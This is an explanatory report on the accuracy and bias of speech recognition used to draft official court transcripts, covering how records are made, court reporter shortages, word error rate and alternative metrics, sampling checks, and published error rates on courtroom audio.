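# Accuracy and bias of speech recognition used to create official court records

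## How a hearing becomes an official record, and where speech recognition enters

The official record of a hearing is the word-for-word account that the law treats as authoritative, including on appeal. Traditionally, a licensed or appointed court reporter takes down what people say, usually in machine shorthand. Many courts now make audio recordings instead. In some of these courts, automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded or live speech into text, produces a first draft for a person to correct. Any errors that person misses stay in the record that an appeal court relies on.

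Appeal judges did not see the trial. In American law, they start by presuming that the judgment was right, and the person appealing has to show the error from the record. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, California's chief justice, Guerrero (2026), repeated her court's earlier warning that the lack of a verbatim record will "frequently be fatal" to an appeal.

Lawyers in long trials need the record sooner. They order each day's transcript to plan cross-examination and closing arguments, and when the two sides dispute an answer the reporter can read it back, as a defence lawyers' leader explained in The Marshall Project's 2019 article *In Court, Where Are Siri and Alexa?*. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2024), which advises the state legislature, describes two uses unrelated to appeals. A record settles what a restraining order forbids when the parties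 remember it differently, and the commission that investigates judges for misconduct has trouble resolving a complaint without one. Victims also want transcripts, and in *Victims’ Commissioner welcomes AI court transcripts pilot*, the commissioner for England and Wales backs a campaign to give victims and families better access to them.

### Capturing speech and certifying a transcript

Making the record takes two steps, and much of the confusion about software comes from treating them as one. First, someone captures the speech in shorthand notes or a recording. Later, if a party or judge asks for a transcript or a rule requires one, a person turns the notes or recording into ordinary text and signs it as a true account, which makes it a certified transcript.

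The U.S. Code's *Title 28*, which governs the federal courts, treats recording a proceeding and transcribing it as separate steps. A court may record proceedings by "shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording, or any other method", subject to regulations and the judge's approval. The reporter, or another individual designated by the court, certifies the original notes or recording and files them with the clerk, who keeps them for at least ten years. When a party orders a transcript, the reporter or designated individual transcribes the requested parts and certifies the transcript too. The certified transcript is "prima facie" correct, meaning that it is presumed correct until someone shows otherwise. A transcript is official only if it is made from records that the reporter or designated individual has certified.

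According to the Federal Judicial Center, the law that first created federal court reporters' duties had them record proceedings "by shorthand or by mechanical means". Congress allowed sound recording in 1965, and in 1982 it dropped the rule that an official reporter attend every session. Today the district judge chooses the recording method, according to the U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Reporting Program*.

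The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* describes the three main methods of capturing a hearing. A stenotype reporter presses several keys at once, and each combination makes a word or part of one. A voice writer repeats everything that is said and describes gestures, speaking into a microphone inside a mask so that nobody else in the room hears. In electronic recording, court equipment records audio or video while an operator keeps notes of who is speaking. In Michigan, according to Shankleton-Novess, these notes also include names, technical terms and dollar amounts that the typist who later turns the recording into a transcript could not otherwise spell or verify.

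Voice writing, one of these older methods, already uses speech recognition. *The Job That AI Was Supposed to Kill Needs More Humans* (Pohle, 2026) profiles a Louisiana voice writer who dictates into a speech-to-text program and then refines the text. Her program processes a single trained voice, captured at close range inside a sound-dampening mask, whereas a courtroom recording contains several untrained voices, some of them far from a microphone and talking over each other.

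### Four ways of producing a transcript

In the oldest arrangement, a court reporter handles the record from the hearing to the signed transcript. The reporter takes shorthand, which software converts into draft English. Before certifying the draft, the reporter often sends it to a proofreader or to a scopist, an editor who cleans it up. *Capturing the Record* (2025), from the American paralegals' association NALA, describes this sequence. California's licensing test for reporters requires 97.5 per cent accuracy over ten minutes at 200 words a minute, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. A reporter in the room can also ask a witness who mumbles to repeat an answer, which someone listening to a recording later cannot do.

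Other courts record the hearing and have a person type the transcript. A 2015 study by the National Center for State Courts, which The Marshall Project cites, counted fourteen American states that used recorders instead of court reporters, with people still typing the transcripts. North Dakota stopped using stenographers in 2026. Its court administrator told Pohle that people had paid hundreds of dollars for a stenographer's transcript, compared with $10 for an electronic recording. That comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because the $10 doesn't cover typing a transcript.

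Another method is to have software draft the transcript from a recording and a person check it. Court News Ohio's *Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts* describes how Tina Riedel, the reporter for the county's common pleas court, does this. She attends every hearing to monitor the microphones and recording software. When someone orders a transcript, she loads the audio file into the program, which drafts an hour of hearing in under 15 minutes. She then checks the draft against the full audio and corrects it. "Nothing is certified straight from AI," her judge says. The two estimate that the software has cut her time by about half, but they speak for a single court that likes the product. When a lawyer and a witness go back and forth quickly, Riedel often finds the draft too hard to clean up, so she deletes it and types the passage from scratch. This matters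 because the questioning of witnesses is a large part of what people order transcripts for.

Since 1 November 2025, trial courts in Kerala, in southern India, have had to use a tool called Adalat.AI to take down witnesses' testimony, which judges previously wrote out themselves or dictated to a typist, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*. England and Wales are still testing such software. Contracted companies produce Crown Court transcripts there, and the courts service is studying whether Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry of Justice developed in-house, could meet the required accuracy standards faster and for less money, according to Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records*. Demand for transcripts will presumably rise, because the government has promised victims free transcripts of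 sentencing remarks from spring 2027. The minister, Sarah Sackman, accepted in a written answer to Parliament that the software will need safeguards to catch and correct its errors, according to Solicitor News' *AI-Generated Transcripts Piloted in Criminal Proceedings as Government Acknowledges Error Risks*.

Courts also use machine text that nobody has checked, mostly as live captions, notes or searchable text. In *How AI Is Changing Courtroom Recording and Transcription*, JAVS, which sells courtroom recording systems, recommends AI-assisted text for live accessibility, for speeding up transcription and for routine proceedings that need no certified record. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* includes a separate project in which English judges are trying Justice Transcribe in place of handwritten notes. India's Supreme Court is harder to classify. It has produced searchable text of constitutional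 hearings in near real time since 2023, and Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) describes that text as being for the record. However, no higher court will decide a case on it, because the court's rulings cannot be appealed. In US federal courts, raw output has no official standing because Title 28 requires an individual's certificate.

### How speech recognition works

A speech recognition system takes in audio and outputs the sequence of words it scores as most probable. For audio X, this is the word sequence W that maximizes P(W | X), the probability of those words given that audio.

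Older systems estimated P(W | X), the probability of the words W given the audio X, with separate models. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) lists three: an acoustic model that mapped audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model that mapped speech sounds to written characters, and a language model that built those characters into words and longer stretches of text. The usual mathematical basis for this division is Bayes' rule, by which P(W | X) is proportional to P(X | W) × P(W). The first factor measures how well the sound fits the words. The second comes from the language model and measures how likely anyone is to say those words, regardless of the audio.

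Current "end-to-end" systems replace the separate parts with a single model that maps sound directly onto words. Developers train it on very large collections of recordings paired with transcripts. Whisper, a widely used open-source model from OpenAI, produces text one piece at a time, basing each piece on both the audio and the text already produced. Like the language model in older systems, the single model has learned which words tend to follow which, and it relies more on that knowledge where the sound is poor.

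Speech recognition systems produce real, correctly spelled words in an order that often looks natural, and nothing on the page marks the doubtful ones. Harrington and colleagues ran a version of Whisper on recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, each with his own microphone in a quiet room. In 69 places, the researchers could not reliably make out what the speaker had said. The software supplied words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without any sign that something was missing, where a human typist would be expected to write "inaudible". However, many of the wrong words in the study made no sense in their sentence (one speaker's "music or radio" became "music already"), and a careful checker has a fair chance of noticing those.

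A court transcript must also show who said the words. Working this out is called speaker attribution, which engineers call diarisation when a machine does it. Harrington and colleagues used single-speaker extracts because the software does this poorly.

### Why courts turn to it

Speech recognition is entering courts partly because the software has improved and partly because many courts cannot find enough reporters. In 2005 the best systems had a word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken, of 20 to 30 per cent. When Iowa's courts looked into real-time speech-to-text in 2009, they found it "not sufficiently advanced". Harrington and colleagues put the error rate of the leading systems at around 4.4 per cent now, on a public test of general speech rather than court hearings.

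California has the best figures on hearings without a verbatim record. Guerrero cites a state commission's estimate that, in the year to March 2024, the state's courts held over a million hearings and trials in family, probate and larger civil cases without providing any means of creating an official transcript. A party could still hire a private reporter, for more than $3,000 a day according to CalMatters (2025). Los Angeles alone counted more than 332,000 hearings with no verbatim record in 2023. Trial court surveys published in California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California* found that 71.3 per cent of family, probate and larger civil hearings between April 2023 and March 2026 had no verbatim record (3,007,651 of 4,214,365). The share was 72.4 per cent in the first three months of 2026.

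The state's courts employed 1,101 reporters in 2026 and say they need 458 more. Two years earlier, the Legislative Analyst's Office reported a gap of 691. Most of the narrowing must come from a lower estimate of need, because between January 2023 and March 2026 the courts hired the equivalent of 381.8 full-time reporters and lost 366.3, a gain of 15.5. The earlier estimate was based on 1.25 reporters for every judicial officer, and the current one uses half that ratio for larger civil cases and for estates.

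National data are sparser and inconsistent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 17,700 jobs in 2024, including those of people who caption live television. It projects no change by 2034, with about 1,700 openings a year as people retire or move on. AAERT's *2025 Court Reporting Industry Trends Report* (2025) estimates that there are as few as 23,000 stenographers, after a drop of "up to" 21 per cent "across key states". AAERT represents digital reporters, who stand to gain from a shortage of stenographers. Pohle makes a stronger claim with apparently the same figure, describing a nationwide fall of 21 per cent over a decade. In the National Center for State Courts' *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*, more than half of those surveyed in 2026 reported staff shortages, but they expected the lasting shortages to be of clerks, so the survey is weak evidence of a shortage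 of stenographers.

Californians also disagree about what caused the shortage of court reporters. Reporters' professional associations and a union told the state Supreme Court that the courts had caused at least part of it through poor management and spending choices. They expect supply to recover now that California licenses voice writers and has made it easier for reporters from other states to work there. The courts point to a shrinking, ageing profession. Active licences fell from 7,503 in 2009–10 to 5,584 in 2022–23, and nearly half of current licences were issued at least 30 years ago.

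The evidence partly supports both explanations. After budget cuts in the decade before 2018, many courts adopted policies of not providing reporters in ordinary civil cases, so money was a factor early on. In 2022–23 the court in Kings County had filled 15 per cent of its estimated need for reporters and the court in San Mateo 84 per cent. A statewide lack of reporters cannot explain that difference by itself, though reporters do cluster in a few counties and usually have to appear in person. Licensing and hiring figures also give some support to the associations' optimism about voice writers. California issued 35 new licences in 2021–22, a pandemic year and the last before it admitted voice writers, and 176 in 2024–25. Voice writers made up 48.1 per cent of the courts' recent hires, but departures have so far nearly offset the courts' hiring.

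Speech recognition cannot help when a hearing was never captured, which is California's immediate problem. State law bars electronic recording in most of the cases in these figures, and only Texas and New York are as restrictive, according to the state's Judicial Council. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court ordered an exception for people who cannot afford a private reporter. Once a court does record its hearings, transcription becomes the bottleneck. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that transcribing by hand takes four to ten times the length of the recording. The National Court Reporters Association, defending stenography in *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), uses the same slowness as an argument against recording. A program that drafts a transcript of an hour of audio in 15 minutes is therefore attractive, provided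 that checking the draft does not take up the time saved.

### Depositions, police interviews and probation notes

Lawyers, police forces and probation services also use speech recognition software, but under different rules. Readers can easily mistake news about these uses for news about the official record.

In the United States, a deposition is sworn questioning of a witness outside the courtroom before trial, often with a freelance reporter hired by a law firm. (In India, the word covers testimony in court, as in Kerala's order.) On 4 December 2026, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law does not require certified reporters to prepare deposition transcripts. A trial court had struck out a transcript prepared with Skribe.ai software, and the ruling also stops courts from banning such software outright, according to ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts*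 (2026). The decision is about depositions, and Texas remains one of the most restrictive states about recording inside its courtrooms.

Police interviews take place before any court is involved, and the House of Lords Public Services Committee has held an inquiry into their transcription in Britain. Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise their meetings. The ministry regularly publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the hours saved but, as Harrington and colleagues point out, no measure of accuracy. The published figures therefore do not show whether Justice Transcribe is fit to draft Crown Court transcripts.

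## Measuring the accuracy of a transcript

Judging whether Justice Transcribe or any other program is fit for court use takes a measure of its errors. Engineers nearly always use word error rate, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends, according to guidance from the University of Melbourne. Someone first makes a careful human transcript of the same audio, known as the reference transcript. A scoring program then lines up the two texts word by word and counts the differences:

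WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of the right ones), D the number of deletions (spoken words missing from the output) and I the number of insertions (extra words in the output). N is the number of words in the reference transcript.

Harrington and colleagues show the main weakness of the formula with a four-word sentence, "I was at home".

| Software's output | Error | Calculation | Word error rate |
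|---|---|---|---|
| He was at home | one substitution | (1 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 25% |
| I was home | one deletion | (0 + 1 + 0) / 4 | 25% |
| I was not at home | one insertion | (0 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 25% |

Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words, regardless of whether they change the meaning. If a witness says "I was at home", the transcripts "I was home", "He was at home" and "I was not at home" all get the same score because each contains one error. The first keeps the witness's meaning, but the second refers to a different person and the third contradicts the witness's alibi.

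Word error rate also doesn't measure whether words are attributed to the right speaker. A transcript with every word right has a word error rate of zero even if it attributes the witness's answer to the lawyer. Researchers therefore test speaker attribution separately, as the speech recognition vendor Speechmatics tells legal buyers.

Word error rate isn't a true percentage, because enough insertions can push it past 100. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, the software transcribed "summer's" as "some of us". The usual formula counts this as one substitution and two insertions, or three errors for a single spoken word. The researchers counted it as one error to avoid inflating the total. They found 1,341 errors, around 10 per cent of the text, so the conventional word error rate for the same recordings is presumably higher. Buyers can't directly compare that 10 per cent with a vendor's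 figure, because the errors are counted differently.

### From percentages to pages

Suppose a full trial day produces a transcript of 50,000 words, or 200 pages of 250 words. At a word error rate of 0.5 per cent, the transcript contains 250 errors, or a little more than one a page. At 4.4 per cent, the figure for the leading systems on a public test of general speech, it contains 2,200 errors, or 11 a page. At 10 per cent, it contains 5,000 errors, or 25 a page, which is about one per line on a standard 25-line American transcript page.

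The 4.4 per cent is an average over easy and hard material. On the same public test, the top system gets about 2 per cent of words wrong when people read aloud and between 5 and 12 per cent when they speak spontaneously. Testimony is mostly spontaneous, so without measurements from a court's own hearings, 2,500 to 6,000 errors a day is a safer guess than 2,200. The error rate will also vary within a transcript. It is close to 2 per cent when a judge reads out a standard instruction, and probably above 12 per cent when counsel argue with each other.

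### How the reference transcript changes the score

The formula counts every difference from the reference transcript as an error by the software. If the reference has "gonna" and the software printed "going to", the formula counts errors that few readers would consider mistakes.

Careful human transcribers differ a lot from each other. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. Linguists who knew the dialect made one transcript. The other three were professional transcripts ordered as verbatim. Two came from the company Rev, the second with a request for transcribers suited to the accent, and one came from a competitor, Amberscript. The researchers treated one human transcript as the reference and another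 as the output, and found word error rates between them of about 10 to 20 per cent.

Transcribers can differ without mishearing, so these differences don't show that professionals mishear one word in ten. The largest group of differences that the researchers could explain came from how literally each transcriber took "verbatim", such as whether they kept "um" and "uh", false starts and repeated words. The second largest came from grammar, where one transcriber kept a feature of the dialect and another wrote the standard form. Contractions and spellings such as "gonna", the usual textbook example, accounted for very few.

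The researchers also scored two speech recognition systems, Rev's own and OpenAI's Whisper, against each human transcript. A system's word error rate could change by 5 per cent (presumably percentage points) depending on which transcript was the reference. That difference is larger than the leading systems' entire error rate of 4.4 per cent, although it was measured on much harder audio. Rev's software agreed best with Rev's human transcripts, and it had learned from transcribers who followed the same style guide. A vendor that supplies both the software and the reference transcript can therefore get a better score without the software recognising speech any better. The seven researchers, five of whom worked for Rev, concluded that a single reference transcript may not be enough to support a claim about performance.

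Court tests need particular care with grammar, because the person making the reference transcript may correct what a witness said. If a witness says "they was" and the reference has "they were", the test counts an error against software that printed the witness's actual words but not against software that made the same correction. Rev's guide tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which could justify either keeping "they was" or correcting it. A test that uses a corrected reference favors software that changes witnesses' words, mostly those of people who speak a non-standard dialect.

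Courts' own style rules can settle some of what a reference transcript should include. The Military Court Service's *Statement of Requirement*, which sets the terms for transcribing British courts martial, specifies verbatim transcripts without "ums" and "ers". A reference transcript for testing software there should leave them out too. Otherwise, each "um" that a program omits, as the contract requires, counts as a deletion error.

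The same document tells transcribers to mark unclear speech as "indistinct", but the usual scoring method is too lenient when software guesses instead. Harrington and colleagues excluded speech they could not make out themselves, so the software's guesses there did not affect its score. A court that wants such speech marked "indistinct" could reasonably count each guess as an error, but it has to say so before the test.

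Correcting the software's draft to make the reference is quicker than typing it from scratch, but it lets errors through. Harrington and colleagues worked this way, and although all three went over the text in turn, they found that their first rounds had missed several of the software's errors. A missed error appears in both the reference and the draft, so the scoring program counts it as correct and the word error rate comes out too low. For a test that will decide a purchase, it seems worth paying someone to type the reference from the audio without seeing the draft.

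### Weighting errors by their effect

People who measure live subtitles have tried to fix the "I was at home" problem by giving errors different weights. Their NER model, in the form the University of Melbourne sets out, is:

NER accuracy = (N − E − R) / N

N is again the number of words spoken, E is edition errors (words left out), and R is recognition errors (wrong words). A human scorer weights each error by how much it harms a viewer's understanding. If a trivial error counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1, then transcribing "I was at home" as "I was home" scores 93.75 per cent, and transcribing it as "I was not at home" scores 75 per cent. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, treats 98 per cent as acceptable for live television subtitles.

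This is better than counting every error equally, but it suits television more than trials. With those weights, a 50,000-word transcript whose only mistake is a "not" inserted into the alibi scores 99.998 per cent. The scorer also judges what a viewer would understand, and may not know that the case depends on whether a payment was made on the fifth or the fifteenth. Scoring a programme can take 10 to 15 times its length, which for five hours of testimony means 50 to 75 hours.

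A cheaper alternative is to have software compare meanings. Measures such as SemDist and BERTScore use a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and then calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, and it falls as they diverge. SemDist makes this comparison for sentences and BERTScore for words. Harmless variants such as "gonna" and "going to" should lower the score only slightly. But "I was at home" and "I was not at home" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so a model can give them similar vectors even though one contradicts the other. Harrington and colleagues add that the scores are hard to interpret. For example, it isn't obvious what a lawyer should do about a transcript that scored 0.93.

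None of these measures can replace reading the errors. Word error rate is useful for ranking systems on the same audio with the same reference transcript. For other purposes, a list of the errors is more useful to a court than the total number of errors, especially when it shows errors in names, numbers, negatives and speaker labels.

### The standards people are held to

The clearest figure for finished transcripts comes from England and Wales. Sackman (2025) stated in *Law Reporting*, a written answer to Parliament, that companies producing Crown Court transcripts must by contract reach 99.5 per cent accuracy, and that the government was "targeting a similar level of accuracy in AI transcripts". If accuracy here means 100 per cent minus the word error rate, the target allows a word error rate of at most 0.5 per cent, about a ninth of the leading systems' 4.4 per cent.

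The answer doesn't define accuracy. It doesn't specify whether a wrong speaker label or a missing comma counts as an error, who checks the transcripts or how much of each they check. Politicians have also given different figures. Heidi Alexander, answering another MP as justice minister, wrote that transcripts must be 100 per cent accurate, according to the Law Gazette. Acolad's *MOJ-Authorised Transcription Provider*, the sales page of a company that transcribes Crown Court hearings in London and Leeds, advertises a 99 per cent accuracy rate. Taken literally, that means twice the error rate the contract allows. More likely the company has rounded the figure or counts errors differently, but a buyer can't tell which without knowing the method.

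Accuracy requirements in other contracts vary widely. One American office that runs administrative hearings (disputes with government agencies, heard outside the ordinary courts) required at least 98 per cent in a tender listed on BidNet Direct. That would allow 1,000 errors in the 50,000-word trial day. The Military Court Service asks only for "consistently high" accuracy and requires any error to be fixed within 72 hours of being reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Statement of Work* (2024) uses the words "record verbatim" to describe the task of federal court reporters, and refers to Title 28.

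Most court rules don't set a numerical accuracy standard either. Speechmatics, which sells speech recognition, tells customers that no formal court rule sets one acceptable word error rate for all legal work. It cites the federal rule on depositions, under which an officer certifies that the transcript "accurately records the witness's testimony". A vendor is not the best authority on court rules, but Title 28 is consistent with the claim, as it sets no percentage for federal transcripts.

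Rules on who may become a court reporter set minimum accuracy percentages. In Kansas, candidates take down three five-minute dictations, at 180, 200 and 225 words a minute, and must transcribe each with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The Kansas Judicial Branch converts this into a maximum of 45, 50 and 57 errors respectively. The Texas Judicial Branch's *Court Reporters Certification* sets the same speeds and accuracy. The National Court Reporters Association's *Registered Professional Reporter (RPR)* describes the main national certificate, which also uses these standards and gives candidates 75 minutes to turn their notes into a transcript.

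In 2024, the Legislative Analyst's Office reported that the pass mark for California's court reporter exam was 97.5 per cent. Candidates had two and a half hours to prepare the transcript, according to the Court Reporters Board of California. A state law, AB 3252, has since aligned the exam with the national one, according to LACCRA, an association of Los Angeles court reporters. LegalFina's *Section § 8020*, a commentary on the state code, now gives the pass mark as 95 per cent.

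The exam's 95 per cent pass mark is a poor benchmark for software because it doesn't measure the accuracy of certified transcripts. This is true even for software with a 4.4 per cent word error rate, or 95.6 per cent accuracy. The exam tests how well someone takes down unfamiliar speech at a fixed speed and then transcribes it against the clock. Before certifying a transcript, a working reporter can look up names, check doubtful passages and send the draft to a scopist or proofreader. At 95 per cent accuracy, the transcript of a trial day would contain 2,500 errors, which nobody would accept in a certified record. The pass mark is also the minimum for a beginner, so it is weak evidence of how accurate experienced reporters are.

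Examiners also count errors differently. *Grading Guidelines For The California Certificate in Realtime Reporting Exam*, from CalDRA, an association of deposition reporters, counts a plural written as a singular as an error, and grades capital letters if the candidate uses both upper and lower case. Candidates get any proper names beforehand. A candidate who leaves two gaps of ten or more words fails automatically. In a 1,000-word test, two such gaps would add as little as two percentage points to the word error rate.

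The fairest human comparison for a raw machine draft is an exam in realtime reporting, where the reporter's shorthand appears immediately as English text. CalDRA's exam grades five minutes at 200 words a minute and allows 40 errors, which makes the pass mark 96 per cent. NCRA's *Certified Realtime Reporter (CRR)* has the same speed, length and pass mark, and does not allow editing. The best software would quite possibly pass on word accuracy, since its error rate on read speech is about 2 per cent. That counts in its favour, but it applies to unedited drafts of clear dictation. A finished machine-assisted transcript should be compared with a finished human transcript of the same hearing, scored by the same rules.

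### Checking a sample

Few courts can afford to retype whole hearings to find out how accurate their transcripts are. They can check a sample instead, as long as they know how much they can conclude from it.

Suppose a supplier's true error rate is exactly 0.5 per cent and a court checks 5,000 words chosen at random. On average it will find 25 errors, but luck will move the count up or down. If errors fall independently of each other, 95 samples in 100 will give a rate within

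p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate and n the number of words in the sample. With p = 0.005 and n = 5,000, the range is roughly 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, or 15 to 35 errors. So a count of 30 doesn't prove that the supplier has broken a 99.5 per cent contract, and a count of 20 doesn't prove that it has kept to it. Narrowing the range to 0.4 to 0.6 per cent takes about 19,000 words, because halving the margin requires four times the sample.

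In practice the range is wider, because errors come in clusters. Harrington and colleagues found runs of consecutive wrong words, a fifteen-word utterance that the software had printed twice, and one gap where it had skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words. A single gap of that size in a 5,000-word sample adds a full percentage point to the measured error rate, which is twice the total the contract allows. If clustering doubled the margin, the same sample would give anything from about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. How much clustering widens the range depends on the recordings, and a court can estimate this from how much the error rate varies between the passages it samples.

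A workable check might go like this:

1. Pick random times in the recordings, and take about 100 words of speech from each, so that 5,000 words means 50 short passages. Many short passages are less exposed to clustering than a few long ones. Choosing times in the audio, and not pages of the transcript, also gives skipped speech a fair chance of turning up.
2. Have someone type those passages without seeing the transcript, following style rules that the court and the supplier have agreed beforehand. At four to ten times the length of the audio, half an hour of speech takes two to five hours.
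3. Count substitutions, deletions and insertions, count wrong speaker labels separately, and keep the list of errors.
4. Publish the counts and the number of words along with the percentage.

Ireland's Courts Service tested a system that helps judges and staff search recordings, and reported 585 errors in more than 30,000 hand-checked words, a word error rate of 2.2 per cent (TheStory.ie, *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system*, 2026). But 585 errors in 30,000 words is 1.95 per cent, and a larger number of words would make the rate lower still. A rate of 2.2 per cent would require a total of about 26,600 words. The Courts Service may have averaged the rates of separate recordings, or divided by a different word count. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because both figures describe the same words.

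A 5,000-word sample is good at exposing an inaccurate supplier. At a true error rate of 4.4 per cent, it would contain about 220 errors, and chance would almost never reduce that to 25. The sample protects the parties in a particular case much less well. If a court checks 5,000 words of a 50,000-word day, it has a one in ten chance of catching a single wrongly inserted "not".

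## Error rates on courtroom speech

Published tests of speech recognition on legal proceedings report word error rates from about 2 to 18 per cent, a range too wide to show whether the software is good enough for court records. The two tests with the most reliable methods date from 2022 and 2024, and organisations with a stake in the software ran the newer tests. A court choosing a system in 2026 therefore has to rely partly on general benchmarks and partly on research on similar recordings, such as council meetings and police video.

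### General benchmarks in 2026

Harrington and colleagues took the leading systems' average error rate of 4.4 per cent from the Open ASR Leaderboard on 25 November 2026. In March the best average was 5.42 per cent, according to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper that the organisers have since updated. If the test recordings stayed the same, errors fell by about a fifth in eight months.

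These averages come from clips that mostly last 30 seconds or less. The organisers also test systems on longer recordings, which are more like a hearing, and the error rates are higher. In March the best system on long recordings, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had a word error rate of 7.32 per cent. Cohere's Transcribe, the best model that anyone can download and run, had 9.73 per cent, compared with 5.42 per cent on short clips. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the long recordings include different material, such as research interviews. Still, for a court that has only public benchmarks, about 7 per cent is a better starting estimate than 4.4 per cent. At 7.32 per cent, the transcript of a 50,000-word trial day would have 3,660 errors.

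Even that may be optimistic. Before scoring, the organisers remove punctuation, capital letters and filler words from both texts, which is fair for ranking systems, but readers of a transcript need the punctuation. The organisers also can't rule out that a developer trained its model on some of the test recordings. None of the twelve collections of recordings comes from a courtroom. The closest are probably business meetings and speeches in the European Parliament.

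### Tests on legal proceedings

Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2022), in *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings*, tested software on about 12 hours of hearings from two cases. Amazon's commercial service had an average word error rate of 12.3 per cent, and a medium-sized version of Whisper had 12.4 per cent. Amazon's rate was 8.7 per cent in one case and 16.2 per cent in the other, and Whisper's rates were 9.6 and 15.3 per cent. The researchers don't explain the difference. Since both cases came from the same court, a test that covers only one or two hearings may mislead a buyer.

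Supreme Court hearings are easier to transcribe than trials in one respect, because they consist of lawyers' arguments, without witnesses. The researchers describe the speakers as mostly homogeneous. The reference transcripts may favour Amazon, because legal professionals made the project's transcripts by correcting Amazon's output.

*The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems* (Garneau and Bolduc, 2024) compared the output of Amazon, Google and Whisper with court reporters' transcripts of 30.6 hours of French audio from Quebec. About 24 hours came from the Charbonneau Commission, a public inquiry that sat from 2012 to 2015, and the rest from 16 judgments that judges read aloud. The overall word error rate was 15 per cent for Amazon, 16 for Whisper and 18 for Google. Whisper did better on the judgments (12 per cent) than on the inquiry (18 per cent), as one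 would expect of read speech, but Google's error rate was the same on both and Amazon's was slightly higher on the judgments.

Some of these errors would matter less in English. Many French word endings are silent, so "présente" and "présentes" sound the same, but the usual formula counts confusing them as a full error. Garneau and Bolduc measured how different each wrong word sounded from the right one. Mistakes that sounded like the right word were mostly in gender, number, verb tense and homophones, while those that sounded different were mostly in names, slang and dialect. The paper is unfinished here and has an "X" in place of each system's average. In an average inquiry document of 8,143 words, Whisper left out 530 words and Amazon 369.

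In 2023, India's Supreme Court issued a tender for software that would transcribe speech live and show the text on courtroom screens. Verma (2023), in *Analyzing the Endeavours of the Supreme Court of India*, objected that five sample videos and about 60 days were not enough for a supplier to build reliable software, given the judges' varied accents and the noise in court. Verma was criticising a plan and had no measured error rate for the court's own transcripts.

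Researchers at Adalat AI, whose tool Kerala's trial courts have to use, have since measured their own software's errors on Supreme Court hearings. *Slots Are Not Speakers* (Menon, Nethil and Manohar, 2026) covers three hearings of about five hours and one of 18 minutes, in Indian English with some Hindi. The error rate was 15.9 per cent when people had marked in advance who was speaking when. This rate also counts words attributed to the wrong speaker, which made up less than 1 per cent of words in this test.

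The Irish Courts Service's 2.2 per cent error rate is far lower than any of these results and well below the 5 to 12 per cent that the top system on the leaderboard gets on spontaneous speech. In its favour, the recordings came from courthouses across the country, according to TheStory.ie. But the article describes the words as "manually checked", which suggests that someone compared the software's text with the audio instead of typing a separate reference, and people miss errors that way. The checked passages may also have been unusually clear. The Courts Service is cautious about the system, which it is moving to a small live pilot as a search aid for judges and staff.

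| Test | Speech | Amount | Reference | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saadany and colleagues | UK Supreme Court arguments | 12 hours | Corrected Amazon output | Amazon 12.3%, Whisper 12.4% |
| Garneau and Bolduc | Quebec inquiry and judgments, in French | 30.6 hours | Court reporters' transcripts | Amazon 15%, Whisper 16%, Google 18% |
| Menon and colleagues | Indian Supreme Court hearings | About 15 hours | Existing transcripts, completed by hand | 15.9%, with speakers marked in advance |
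| Irish Courts Service | Recordings from Irish courthouses | Over 30,000 words | Manual check | 2.2% |

The UK and Quebec results are now out of date. On the leaderboard's long recordings, the best system in March made about a third fewer errors than the largest version of Whisper (7.32 against 11.2 per cent). If the same reduction held in court, the error rate on the UK hearings would be about 8 per cent today, compared with Whisper's 12.4 per cent. This is a rough guess, and the Indian result is a reason not to rely on it.

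Independent courtroom tests of current systems are very scarce. None of these four provides an independent measurement of current software on English-speaking witnesses, scored against transcripts that someone typed from scratch, which is what a trial court most needs. A U.S. Senate bill from March, the *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence AI in Courts Act of 2026*, would set up a task force to assess, among other things, the accuracy of speech recognition in American courts. England's courts service announced its Crown Court test of Justice Transcribe only in April, according to the Law Gazette. The early results that the Justice AI Unit lists from its tribunal pilots are about workload, with less note-taking and faster preparation of decisions.

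### Microphones, noise and emotion

In the California case about recording hearings, several court reporters and a family lawyer gave sworn declarations against electronic recording. In their experience, microphones don't pick up every speaker, significant portions of the recordings are unintelligible, and the staff who monitor the equipment are busy with other duties. Guerrero did not decide whether recording is as accurate as a reporter. She wrote that a recording is "better than no record at all" and that standard procedures and safeguards should reduce these problems.

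The reporters had an interest in the outcome, and the opinion includes no counts of missed speakers or lost passages. But part of their complaint holds no matter how good the software becomes, because neither a program nor a typist can recover words that no microphone picked up.

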